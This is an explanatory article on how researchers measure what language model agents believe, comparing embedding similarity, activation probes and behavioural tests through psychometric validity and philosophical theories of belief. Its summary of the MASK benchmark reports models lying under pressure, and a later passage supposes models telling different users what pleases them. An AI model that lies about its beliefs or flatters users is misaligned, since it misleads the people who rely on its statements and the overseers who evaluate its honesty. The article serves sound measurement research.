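# Measuring what a language model agent believes: output embeddings, activation probes and behavioural tests

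## What is being measured, and how a measure is validated

Measuring a language model's beliefs means trying to establish what the model takes to be true, as distinct from what it writes on a given occasion. Some researchers do this to catch deception, or to check whether the reasons a model gives for a recommendation match the process behind it; *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives both motives. Others want to know whether a system that works through a long task ends it with the views it had at the start. The evidence comes from three sources: how similar the model's texts are once another program has turned them into vectors, what a simple classifier can read from the model's internal state, and how the model answers and acts. Each yields a number, which researchers often call a belief. In the 1950s, psychologists developed most of the tools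 for judging whether such a number measures what it is said to measure.

### From text to activations to output

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and returns a probability for every possible next token. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through many layers of computation. Herrmann and Levinstein describe two steps in each layer. First, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that in the prompt "New Orleans is in" the vector for "in" comes to carry information about the city. Then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. The last token's vector at the last layer determines the probabilities, which should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana". A program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs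 the model again.

An activation is the vector inside the model at a given layer and token. It typically holds thousands of numbers, and one passage of text produces an activation for every token at every layer. An output embedding is a vector that a separate model, the encoder, computes from text the agent has already written. The two are easy to confuse because many papers, including Herrmann and Levinstein's, also call activations "embeddings". An activation depends on everything in the model's input up to that token, and recording it requires access to the model's internals. Anyone with a copy of the text can compute an output embedding, but the encoder has no access to the computation that produced the text. If an agent writes the same sentence once in earnest and once as a line in a play, the activations may differ even though the output embeddings are identical.

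*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, calls external tools such as a web browser, keeps track of state and loops through reasoning, acting and observing without a person guiding each step. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness feeds it an accumulating context of instructions, earlier messages, tool results and notes. A conversation can change what the agent does next only through that text, since the model's parameters stay fixed unless somebody trains it further. Clearing the context and anything the harness has saved should therefore bring back the original answers, apart from random variation in how the program picks tokens.

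### Three ways to take a reading

A belief-change experiment measures a belief, intervenes, and then measures the belief again. Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether lightning can strike the same place twice, and the agent correctly says it can. Over the next forty turns, another party disputes the claim with plausible-sounding arguments. The researcher then repeats the question.

With output embeddings, the researcher has the agent write a paragraph about the claim before and after the dispute, runs both through an encoder, and computes their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A score near 1 means that the encoder places the texts close together. The researcher would count a low score, or a drift towards a reference text that denies the claim, as a change of belief, but the agent may only have picked up new vocabulary. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu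 and colleagues, 2026), a paper on measuring social concepts with embeddings, argues that such scores mix the concept of interest with topic, style and length, and that researchers too often give a geometric distance the name of a concept without checking that it measures that concept.

To build a linear probe, a researcher trains a simple classifier on a model's activations from statements of known truth value. This yields a truth direction, a line in activation space along which true and false statements separate. She then compares where the activations for the lightning claim fall along that line before and after the dispute. Herrmann and Levinstein liken this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are contemplating. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the experiment on Google's Gemma 3 in *Linear representations in language models can change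 dramatically over a conversation*. They replayed scripted conversations, including one about whether the model is conscious, and took probe readings at successive turns. On questions about the disputed topic, answers that had been classified as factual came out as non-factual and vice versa, while readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. They treat the flip as a warning that a direction found in an empty context may not keep its meaning in a long one, and do not conclude that the model changed its mind.

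Behavioural tests infer belief from what the agent says and does. Its stated belief is its answer to the question. A consistency test checks whether that answer agrees with its other answers. For instance, an agent that says lightning can strike the same place twice should also deny that a tower hit last year is safe this year. An action-revealed belief is one implied by a choice, such as whether an agent repairing a radio mast that has been struck by lightning orders a new lightning rod or leaves it out as unnecessary. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both answers and tool choices before and after ten rounds of debate on moral and safety questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 54.7% of cases, more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet (24.9%), but the two models changed their tool choices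 about as often as each other (40.6% and 40.0%). Geng and colleagues left the study of activations for later work.

### Reliability and validity

Belief is what psychologists call a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl defined in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety is a standard example. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the idea to models, whose capabilities, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly.

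A measure of a construct must be reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when someone repeats it in nearly the same way. If someone asks the agent about lightning twice, in the same words and with the same context, a reliable test gives the same result both times. Some instruments meet this requirement easily. An encoder, for example, returns the same vector for the same text every time, but this doesn't show whether the vector reflects a belief.

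Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. An employer who uses a puzzle to predict job performance can validate it by comparing puzzle scores with performance, without needing to know what the puzzle measures. Cronbach and Meehl addressed cases where no such criterion is fully adequate. They advised writing down how the theory of the construct predicts it will relate to other constructs and to observable things, and then testing those predictions. They called the web of laws describing these relations a nomological network.

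Validation can start from a crude criterion. Cronbach and Meehl's example is temperature, which began with the fact that some objects feel hotter than others. The height of a mercury column agreed with touch well enough for people to take it seriously, then proved more regular than touch, and eventually the kinetic theory of gases explained why. By then, people trusted the thermometer over touch when the two disagreed. An agent's answers about what it believes could likewise serve as a fallible first criterion. A better instrument might one day be trusted over those answers, but no instrument for belief has yet earned that trust.

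Two of their remarks apply to before-and-after experiments. The first is that if a passing influence changes test scores a lot, any one score can reflect the individual's typical behaviour only to a limited extent. The second is that coaching can distinguish good tests from bad ones. A test remains valid if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but if only the score improves, the test measures test-taking. The same applies to the lightning case. Suppose that after the dispute the agent denies the claim, leaves the rod off the mast, and tells a hiker to shelter under a tree that lightning hit last summer. The changed answer then reflects something general. If only the answer to the original question has changed, the effect is like coaching that improves only the score.

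Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this into a procedure. They placed reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible, which they called convergent validity. A measure also needs discriminant validity, meaning it does not track things it is not meant to track. Their classic example of failure is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, less than they did with tests of ordinary mental ability, so there was no reason to think they measured a separate trait.

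Their central observation was that every score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. The variation that comes from the method is called method variance. Separating it from the variation that comes from the trait requires at least two traits and two methods.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher puts 200 claims to one agent and uses each of three methods to measure both its belief in each claim and its familiarity with the topic. These traits are a useful pair because an agent can know a lot about a topic and reject the claim, or know little and accept it.

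For belief, the embedding score is the similarity between the agent's paragraph and a text that affirms the claim. The probe score is the position of the agent's activations along a truth direction, and the behavioural score is the share of the agent's answers and choices that fit the claim. For familiarity, the embedding score is the paragraph's similarity to an encyclopedia article on the topic. A second probe separates well-known topics from obscure ones, and the behavioural score is the share of quiz questions on the topic that the agent gets right.

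All the correlations in this table are invented. Values in parentheses are reliabilities, and values in bold are correlations between different measures of the same trait.

| | Belief, embedding | Familiarity, embedding | Belief, probe | Familiarity, probe | Belief, behaviour | Familiarity, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, embedding | (.90) | | | | | |
| Familiarity, embedding | .78 | (.88) | | | | |
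| Belief, probe | **.30** | .28 | (.85) | | | |
| Familiarity, probe | .25 | **.42** | .45 | (.86) | | |
| Belief, behaviour | **.32** | .26 | **.55** | .22 | (.80) | |
| Familiarity, behaviour | .24 | **.45** | .20 | **.58** | .35 | (.84) |

The bold values meet Campbell and Fiske's minimum requirement of being clearly above zero, although the embedding score for belief agrees only weakly with the other two measures of belief. Each bold value should also be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, which range from .20 to .28 here. All of them are, though the lowest is only .30.

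A harder condition is that a measure should correlate more strongly with another measure of the same trait than with a measure of a different trait that uses the same method. The probe and behavioural scores for belief meet this condition when compared with each other. They correlate at .55, while belief and familiarity correlate at .45 when both are measured by probe and at .35 when both are measured by behaviour. The embedding score for belief falls well short, because it correlates at .78 with the embedding score for familiarity and at only .30 and .32 with the other two belief scores.

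The correlation of .78 between the embedding scores for belief and familiarity falls to .25 when familiarity is measured by probe instead. If the agent really did believe what it is familiar with, the correlation should survive this change of method. The drop of about .5 is a sign of method variance. In this invented case, both embedding scores rise whenever the agent's prose uses a lot of the topic's vocabulary. A researcher who had only the embedding scores would see a strong correlation between two highly reliable measures, and could easily publish a fact about the encoder as a finding about the agent.

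The comparison assumes that the measures are about equally reliable, since a noisy measure correlates poorly with everything and so makes the others look more dependent on method than they are. It also assumes that the methods are independent. If the researcher trained her probe on labels taken from the agent's own answers, part of the .55 correlation between probe and behaviour would come from that training. Similarly, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as the main criterion when comparing models' self-descriptions with their behaviour, because language models acting as judges may share biases with the models under test. Campbell and Fiske also tested whether traits relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, but that test needs at least three traits.

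When methods disagree, the matrix does not show which one is at fault. Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities: neither method measures the trait, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. The third is a serious possibility for belief in language models.

Method variance on this scale also occurs in real data. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same logic to 56 benchmarks, standard tests of models' abilities and safety, using 53 models. A shared score format, such as multiple choice, predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models better than a shared concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the researchers distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all others, the effect of shared concept vanished. One widely used measure of social bias ranked models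 more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell, and a model can miss it through poor reasoning as easily as through prejudice. These benchmarks don't measure belief, but belief tests use many of the same question formats and automated judges, and there is no obvious reason for them to be free of method variance.

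### Why belief has no answer key

Researchers can grade an arithmetic test because they know the answers, but they have no answer key for what a model believes. If they check a belief measure against statements known to be true or false, they learn whether it sorts the statements by truth, and the model may believe some of the false ones or reject some of the true ones.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie under pressure. It distinguishes between the truth, the model's belief and the model's statement. Accuracy is the match between belief and truth, and honesty is the match between statement and belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to have lower honesty scores (−0.60).

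Suppose the forty turns did convince the agent that lightning never strikes twice. A probe that still classifies "lightning can strike twice" as true would match the truth label but be wrong about the agent's belief, while one that classifies it as false would be marked wrong despite measuring the belief correctly. Belief-change experiments deliberately create cases where the agent's belief differs from the truth, and in those cases truth labels can't show whether a probe measures belief correctly.

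Accuracy is still some evidence that a measure tracks belief. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that if models have beliefs at all, part of the reason for saying so is that true beliefs would explain why models perform so well. They conclude that a candidate measure should be mostly accurate on simple, settled facts, but that accuracy is not enough, because true statements about such facts are also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. A probe could track any of these properties and score just as well.

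Ren and colleagues label a model's beliefs by asking it a neutral question three times. If the answer is yes or no, they add two indirect questions, and if the replies conflict, they record "no belief". This is a sensible working definition, but it is itself a behavioural measure. Checking another questionnaire against it would compare two similar methods, which in Campbell and Fiske's terms is closer to testing reliability than validity.

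The remaining option is to make predictions that could fail, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended for constructs without a criterion. Smolin and Wilder (2026) do this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They observe that the field has lacked a systematic way to test whether the concept of belief applies to language models, and they propose one. They infer a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpret it as a credence (a degree of belief), and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find that it is a useful predictor for highly capable models.

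A belief might be expected to predict responses, but not everyone would accept that as sufficient. Cronbach and Meehl anticipated this kind of disagreement with the example of two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the first that it does not. Similarly, someone who thinks a belief must guide action and someone who thinks it must be a particular kind of internal state will disagree about which columns of the same matrix measure belief.

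## What different theories of belief count as evidence

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and most of their theories fall into three families. Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal state with that content, which plays the right part in causing behaviour. Dispositionalists hold that it means being inclined to speak, act and reason in certain ways. Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever the best overall account of its conduct attributes to it. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply these theories to language model agents and conclude that nearly all the theories allow such agents to have beliefs. Even if they are right, the theories differ on what would show that a particular agent believes a particular thing, so they also differ on what the lightning experiment would have to find.

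### Internal states with content

Jerry Fodor gave one of the best-known versions of representationalism. In Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account, it has three conditions: beliefs can be true or false, they have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. One such generalisation is that people who want to stay dry and think it is raining tend to take an umbrella.

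Such a state could be in an agent's activations or in its notes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language model agents. Each resident has a "memory stream", a file of English sentences recording what it has observed, and a language model picks out the important ones and turns them into plans. The sentences can be true or false, and they shape what the resident does, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents meet Fodor's conditions. If so, a researcher could read some of an agent's beliefs by opening a file, but she would still need to check that the file affects what the agent does. If she deletes the line "lightning can strike the same place twice" from the notes of the agent repairing the radio mast, and the agent still makes the same plans, then the belief, if there is one, is somewhere else.

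The equivalent check is harder for activations. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that most naturalistic theories of representation require a state to reliably carry information about the thing it represents, and the system to use that information. A probe tests only the first condition. To test the second, researchers edit the activation and see whether the output changes accordingly. After "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, a model should predict "are" rather than "is". When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, it became worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using that information.

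A representation must also be capable of being wrong. If a frog's neurons fire at flies and occasionally at bees, one could say that the frog mistakes bees for flies, or that it correctly represents "fly or bee". The usual solution is to ask what evolution or learning selected the state to detect. Belief-change experiments often try to produce false beliefs, so they need a way to recognise an internal error. Millière and Buckner describe a test that would work for the lightning case. Suppose the agent now says that lightning never strikes twice. The researcher checks whether the probe also classifies "lightning can strike twice" as false. If it does, she pushes the activation back towards "true". If the agent then answers correctly again, its mistake probably came from that internal state. If the probe had classified the sentence as true throughout, she would have to look for another cause.

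### Patterns of speech, action and inference

A dispositionalist can attribute a belief based on how an agent is inclined to act, without finding any particular internal state. On Robert Stalnaker's definition, a person believes a claim if the actions they are inclined to take would generally get them what they want if the claim and their other beliefs were true. An agent that wants the mast to survive and believes that lightning can strike twice will tend to order the rod. Because choices also depend on desires, a single choice cannot establish a belief. An agent that doesn't order the rod may think the mast is safe, or may care more about the budget.

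Most dispositionalists also count dispositions to think, such as a readiness to infer that the tower hit last year is still at risk. Eric Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised when the claim turns out to be false. On this view, a system that acts and reasons in the right ways but isn't conscious can be at most a borderline case of a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that the extra requirement is justified. They argue that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

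Schwitzgebel allows for borderline cases of belief, which changes how a researcher should read a mixed result. Suppose that after the forty-turn dispute the agent denies that lightning can strike twice but still orders the rod. A representationalist will want to know whether the denial or the order reflects the underlying state. On Schwitzgebel's view, the agent has some of a believer's dispositions and lacks others, and there may be nothing further to discover once that pattern is fully described. A researcher who takes this view should test many kinds of behaviour and report them separately, because averaging them into one score would hide the pattern.

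### The best explanation of conduct

Interpretationists hold that whether a system has beliefs depends on whether attributing them helps explain its behaviour. Daniel Dennett wrote that any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of a Smallville resident whose starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every other resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their replies into the plan. Unless we attribute this goal to the resident, little unifies these conversations or explains why the party gradually took shape.

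Dennett requires that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This rules out thermometers, which can be explained without beliefs, but it doesn't require anything very sophisticated. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and does not require consciousness. They argue that language models seem able to coin a name for something new, such as part of a picture they have just drawn out of text characters. It is hard to see how a system that only passes on the meanings of human-written text could do this. If attributing beliefs and intentions to models is the best way to explain their behaviour, then on the interpretationist view models have them, including the intention to name something.

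Interpretationists disagree about whether internal evidence counts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) contrasts Donald Davidson with David Lewis. Davidson's interpreter works out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. Lewis's interpreter starts from all the physical facts about the speaker, which may include facts about internal mechanisms. A follower of Davidson could therefore ignore a probe reading, while a follower of Lewis could use one to choose between two interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well.

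It is less clear what would count against an interpretation, because an interpreter can explain any odd answer by adding another belief or desire. Anthropologists have faced the same problem when other people's behaviour seemed strange, and *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) recommends borrowing the social sciences' methods for deciding when behaviour is better explained in non-rational terms. Suppose that, in the lightning case, the agent's answer depends mainly on whether "yes" or "no" comes first in the question. A preference for the first option would then predict its answers better than any belief about lightning, and an interpretationist should withdraw the attribution.

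### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein give the most detailed account of what a representationalist should look for in a language model. They study the model's internals because they think its behaviour offers too little evidence. Researchers often measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings. It also isn't clear that models have preferences, and in 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein judged that models did no long-term planning. Researchers can, however, record and edit a model's activations and restart it from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a person. Anyone with access to a model's internals still has this advantage, but the argument that behaviour offers too little evidence has weakened, because agents now carry out long tasks with tools and so produce far more behaviour to study.

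They hope to find a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and uses the tag to determine its output. They propose four criteria for such a representation, each a matter of degree.

**Accuracy.** The readings should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, so a probe should classify "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false. This requirement resembles the principle of charity in philosophy. Someone learning an unknown language from its speakers has to assume that they are mostly right about whether it is raining, but doesn't have to assume the same about monetary policy. Lewis's version of the principle instead attributes to people the errors that anyone might have made on the same evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein considered a similar test of reasonableness and rejected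 it as too hard to apply. Choosing accuracy over reasonableness causes the most trouble in belief-change experiments, because an agent that has read forty turns of plausible argument might reasonably end up with a false belief. Even a very accurate probe may be tracking something other than truth. One early probe did well until researchers added sentences containing "not".

Coherence requires a method's readings of a model's beliefs to fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't. The method should also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A researcher can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even,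 but it must be either even or odd. However, many things other than belief are coherent. The sentences that are true in a well-plotted novel are consistent with one another, so a probe that tracked truth in the novel would pass the test.

**Uniformity** means that the same decoding method should work for every topic, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. If "true" lies in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers, the representation fails this criterion, even if a separate probe for each topic would work perfectly. Uniformity would allow a researcher to train a probe on settled facts and apply it to questions whose answers she doesn't know. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is partly for the researcher's convenience. A model might track truth differently for different topics, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no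 single representation of them. Uniformity also doesn't show that the representation is of truth, since a direction that tracked how familiar a sentence sounds could be just as uniform.

**Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it decides what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and offering it an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It picks the umbrella. If a researcher then pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model picks the newspaper instead, it was probably using the representation. But models also use representations of grammar, so use alone doesn't show that a representation is a belief. Use is also harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. Changing a noun from plural to singular has a predictable effect on the next verb, but the effect of changing a belief depends on what the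 model is trying to do, because true beliefs are as useful for lying as for being honest.

The criteria apply to a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its beliefs should relate from one time to the next, which is the very thing a belief-change experiment measures. The standard Bayesian rule is that someone who learns evidence E should move to a new credence in a hypothesis H equal to the old credence in H given E:

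P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

Here H is the claim that lightning can strike twice, and E is the fact that another party argued against it for forty turns. An agent that regarded the other party as unreliable at the start should barely change its belief in H. If the probe's reading drops sharply, the agent may have changed its belief unreasonably, or the probe may have stopped measuring the same thing. The four criteria do not specify how unstable something can be and still count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest only that it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation.

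In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that a state could meet all four criteria without being a belief. Their example is acceptance, in which someone treats a claim as settled for the purpose at hand without believing it. Philosophers distinguish the two by checking whether the attitude persists across contexts and responds to evidence, as belief does, or varies with the practical stakes, as acceptance does. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to make this distinction, and that researchers need to observe behaviour across many settings. If they are right, even a representationalist can't identify beliefs from activations alone.

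### The objection that models only predict text

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in a language model. Murray Shanahan, whom Herrmann and Levinstein quote, argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no real knowledge, since "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Emily Bender and colleagues argued similarly in a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that reproduce statistical patterns without understanding them.

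Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the way it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, not for tracking the truth, yet people track the truth in many areas because it helps. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) give a corresponding example for models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*: one good way to predict the next word of a physics textbook is to represent some physics. Millière and Buckner call the sceptics' inference the "redescription fallacy". They add that its description of training is out of date, since developers also train models for helpfulness and honesty after the text-prediction stage. The reply convincingly shows that the training goal leaves the question open, but it gives no reason to think that a given model has beliefs. Finding such a reason requires studying the trained model.

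Bender and Alexander Koller raised a different problem in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands talk by undersea cable, and a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in until it can imitate one of them. Then one person describes a catapult they have invented. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot connect the word "catapult" to the object because it has never seen anything on land. If they are right, a language model trained only on text has no states that are about lightning, so a representationalist has nothing to measure.

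Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a sufficiently capable listener could form hypotheses about whatever produced the messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. They do not claim to know what the octopus represents. Lightning also affects a text-only model indirectly, because people saw it and wrote about it. The objection is weak against models that process images as well as text.

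A more recent argument concerns a model's words instead of its internal states. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that an output has literal meaning only if it is produced with certain intentions, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, this undermines any test that treats the agent's "yes" as an assertion. The agent could still have beliefs, since, as Goldstein and Levinstein observe, a person could recite French sentences without understanding them and still have many beliefs.

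### Strong evidence for representations, weak evidence for dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether the models have stable enough dispositions to act. They think nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of the two.

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for representations strong. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without being shown a board or told the rules. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. It also did equally well on a quarter of the possible games, which the researchers had left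 out of its training. Goldstein and Levinstein cite similar work on larger models, including Meta's Llama 2, which represents the locations of cities and the dates of events. There is also some contrary evidence. Othello-GPT seems to rely partly on a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and some models that learn "A is B" fail to conclude that "B is A".

A representation of a board square falls short of a belief that a sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein's account also requires a believer to tag claims as true or false, and Goldstein and Levinstein say they have no full answer to whether this is necessary. Their positive result makes it more likely that there is something for a truth probe to find, but it does not show that any existing probe has found it.

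They call the evidence on dispositions inconclusive. The evidence for dispositions is that coding agents break a large task into parts, write a plan, run tests and try again when something fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as believing that the code has a bug and wanting to fix it. The evidence against is that the agent's goals come from a user's instructions, and it remembers nothing from earlier sessions unless a developer adds a memory. Its behaviour may also reflect a mix of influences from different stages of training and from the prompt, rather than a unified set of goals.

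They consider instability the most serious problem. If a slightly different wording produces a different answer, it is hard to say that the model has a steady view that guides what it does. They offer two replies, and each makes belief harder to measure. The first is that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, so answers from different conversations wouldn't be repeated measurements of the same believer. The second is that the model may have stable beliefs but say different things to please different users, so a researcher couldn't take its answers at face value and would have to find the beliefs some other way.

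Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss Grace Helton's argument that a believer must be able to revise a belief when strong evidence goes against it. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so one might conclude that it has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn from their context, and that this could be enough for beliefs that exist only while the model is processing a conversation. If Helton is right, a belief-change experiment can also provide evidence that there was a belief to change. For example, an agent that revised its view of lightning after reading good meteorological data would meet her requirement.

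Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists to settle, since researchers have complete access to a model's internals but much more limited behavioural evidence. Friedman and Duede would instead start with behaviour. They disagree partly about what can be measured today, and the growth of agents that act over long periods has strengthened Friedman and Duede's case.

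### A more direct case for belief

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think one can show that language models have beliefs without first choosing a theory of belief. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, people constantly say that models answer questions, mean it literally, and are generally reliable at recognising an answer when they get one. Answering a question makes sense only against a background of beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies saying that a model answers also justifies saying that it believes things.

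On this argument, the sceptic has to explain why "answer" means something different when the speaker is a machine. But people also say that a satnav thinks they are on a different road, and few of them mean it literally. Even if the argument succeeds, it is little help with the lightning experiment. The agent answered the question both before and after the dispute, and Cappelen and Dever's reasoning applies equally to both answers. It supports the claim that the agent has beliefs, but it doesn't show whether the belief being tested changed.

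### Which instrument each theory supports

No major theory identifies belief with the similarity between two texts. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist could use embedding scores to quickly compare what an agent writes on two occasions, but only if the scores reflect what the texts assert. For a representationalist, the text is at most an effect of the belief. The table applies each theory to the claim that an agent believes lightning can strike the same place twice.

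| Theory | Main instrument | What would confirm the belief | What would disconfirm it | What is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism (Fodor) | Probe, plus edits to the activations | An internal state carries this content, and editing it changes what the agent says and does | No such state exists, or editing it makes no difference | Embedding similarity; answers that the state does not cause |
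| The four criteria (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Probe, plus edits to the activations | The reading is "true", from a probe that is accurate, coherent and uniform and that reads a state the model uses | The same probe reads "false". If the probe fails the criteria, its reading is no evidence either way | Embedding similarity; high accuracy on its own |
| Dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | Many behavioural tests | The agent says so, draws the right inferences and orders the rod, in varied situations | It does few of these things. A mixed pattern makes it a borderline case | Where or how the model stores the information; a single answer counts for little |
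| Interpretationism (Davidson, Dennett) | Behaviour as a whole | Attributing the belief predicts the agent's conduct better than rival explanations do | A simpler explanation, such as a preference for the first option, predicts it better | Probe readings |
| Interpretationism (Lewis) | Behaviour as a whole, plus internal evidence | The belief is part of the interpretation that best fits all the physical facts | A different interpretation fits those facts better | Nothing physical in principle, though embedding similarity adds little to the text itself |

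## Comparing an agent's outputs by embedding similarity

Researchers and software developers use embedding similarity to judge whether an agent has changed, even though no major theory equates it with belief. The method takes little compute and doesn't require asking the agent questions that might influence its later outputs.

### From two texts to a drift score

Suppose the researcher in the lightning experiment collects five paragraphs from before the dispute and five from after it. She averages the five output embeddings from each occasion, often vectors of 768 numbers, and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages, a and b:

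cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two embedding vectors entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Subtracting the score from 1 gives a distance, which some papers call "drift". The researcher then chooses a cut-off and treats any distance above it as a real change.

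The cut-off is hard to choose because encoders use different parts of the scale. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, looked at sentence pairs that people had rated as almost unrelated. Most encoders gave these pairs similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave them similarities between 0.6 and 1. A researcher therefore has to know how her encoder scores unrelated texts before she can interpret a similarity of 0.7.

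Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, applied the procedure to Moltbook, a social network with more than two million registered AI agents. For each agent with at least ten posts, they compared the average embedding of the first half of its posts with that of the second half. The drift was modest, and smaller for agents that posted more. They also compared the twenty posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the twenty it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer to the post it had commented on, and the results were similar for randomly chosen posts from the same day. They conclude that the agents have strong inertia and interact without influencing one another.

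The comparison with random posts is a good check against shifts in what the whole site is discussing, but it doesn't show that the score would detect a change of mind. An agent that began by defending a claim and ended by attacking it in the same vocabulary could look inert. Averaging may also explain part of the link between activity and stability. An average over many posts is less noisy than an average over a few, so a prolific agent's two averages will tend to be closer together even if its views are no steadier. Li, Li and Zhou mention small samples as a possible reason why occasional posters vary more.

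Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, use a more careful version. They simulated networks of 30 agents posting about climate change, vaccines or gun control. They scored each post by its similarity to a text in favour of a position, minus its similarity to a text against it:

z = cos(post, pro) − cos(post, anti)

Probine and colleagues used an encoder designed to separate stances. They then fitted several models of how opinions spread, and found that agents tended to be pulled towards a single opinion that depended on the language model and the topic. Including this pull cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. They examined the accuracy of their stance score, but warned that the pull may partly reflect the way they measured stance. For example, if the encoder placed all fluent prose about vaccines slightly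 closer to the "pro" text, every agent would seem to be moving towards the same opinion.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) includes semantic drift in a wider index of agent stability and reports that this drift affects nearly half of agents by 600 interactions. The figure is projected from a simulation, so it is weak evidence of how often deployed agents drift.

Developers also build this comparison into software that makes decisions. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined several such tools. A "drift guard" checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its original meaning. A tool in LlamaIndex accepts an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer reaches 0.8, and one in LangChain discards a document as redundant if its similarity score reaches 0.95. Frias read the test suites of four components and found no test in which two texts had similar wording but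 contradicted each other.

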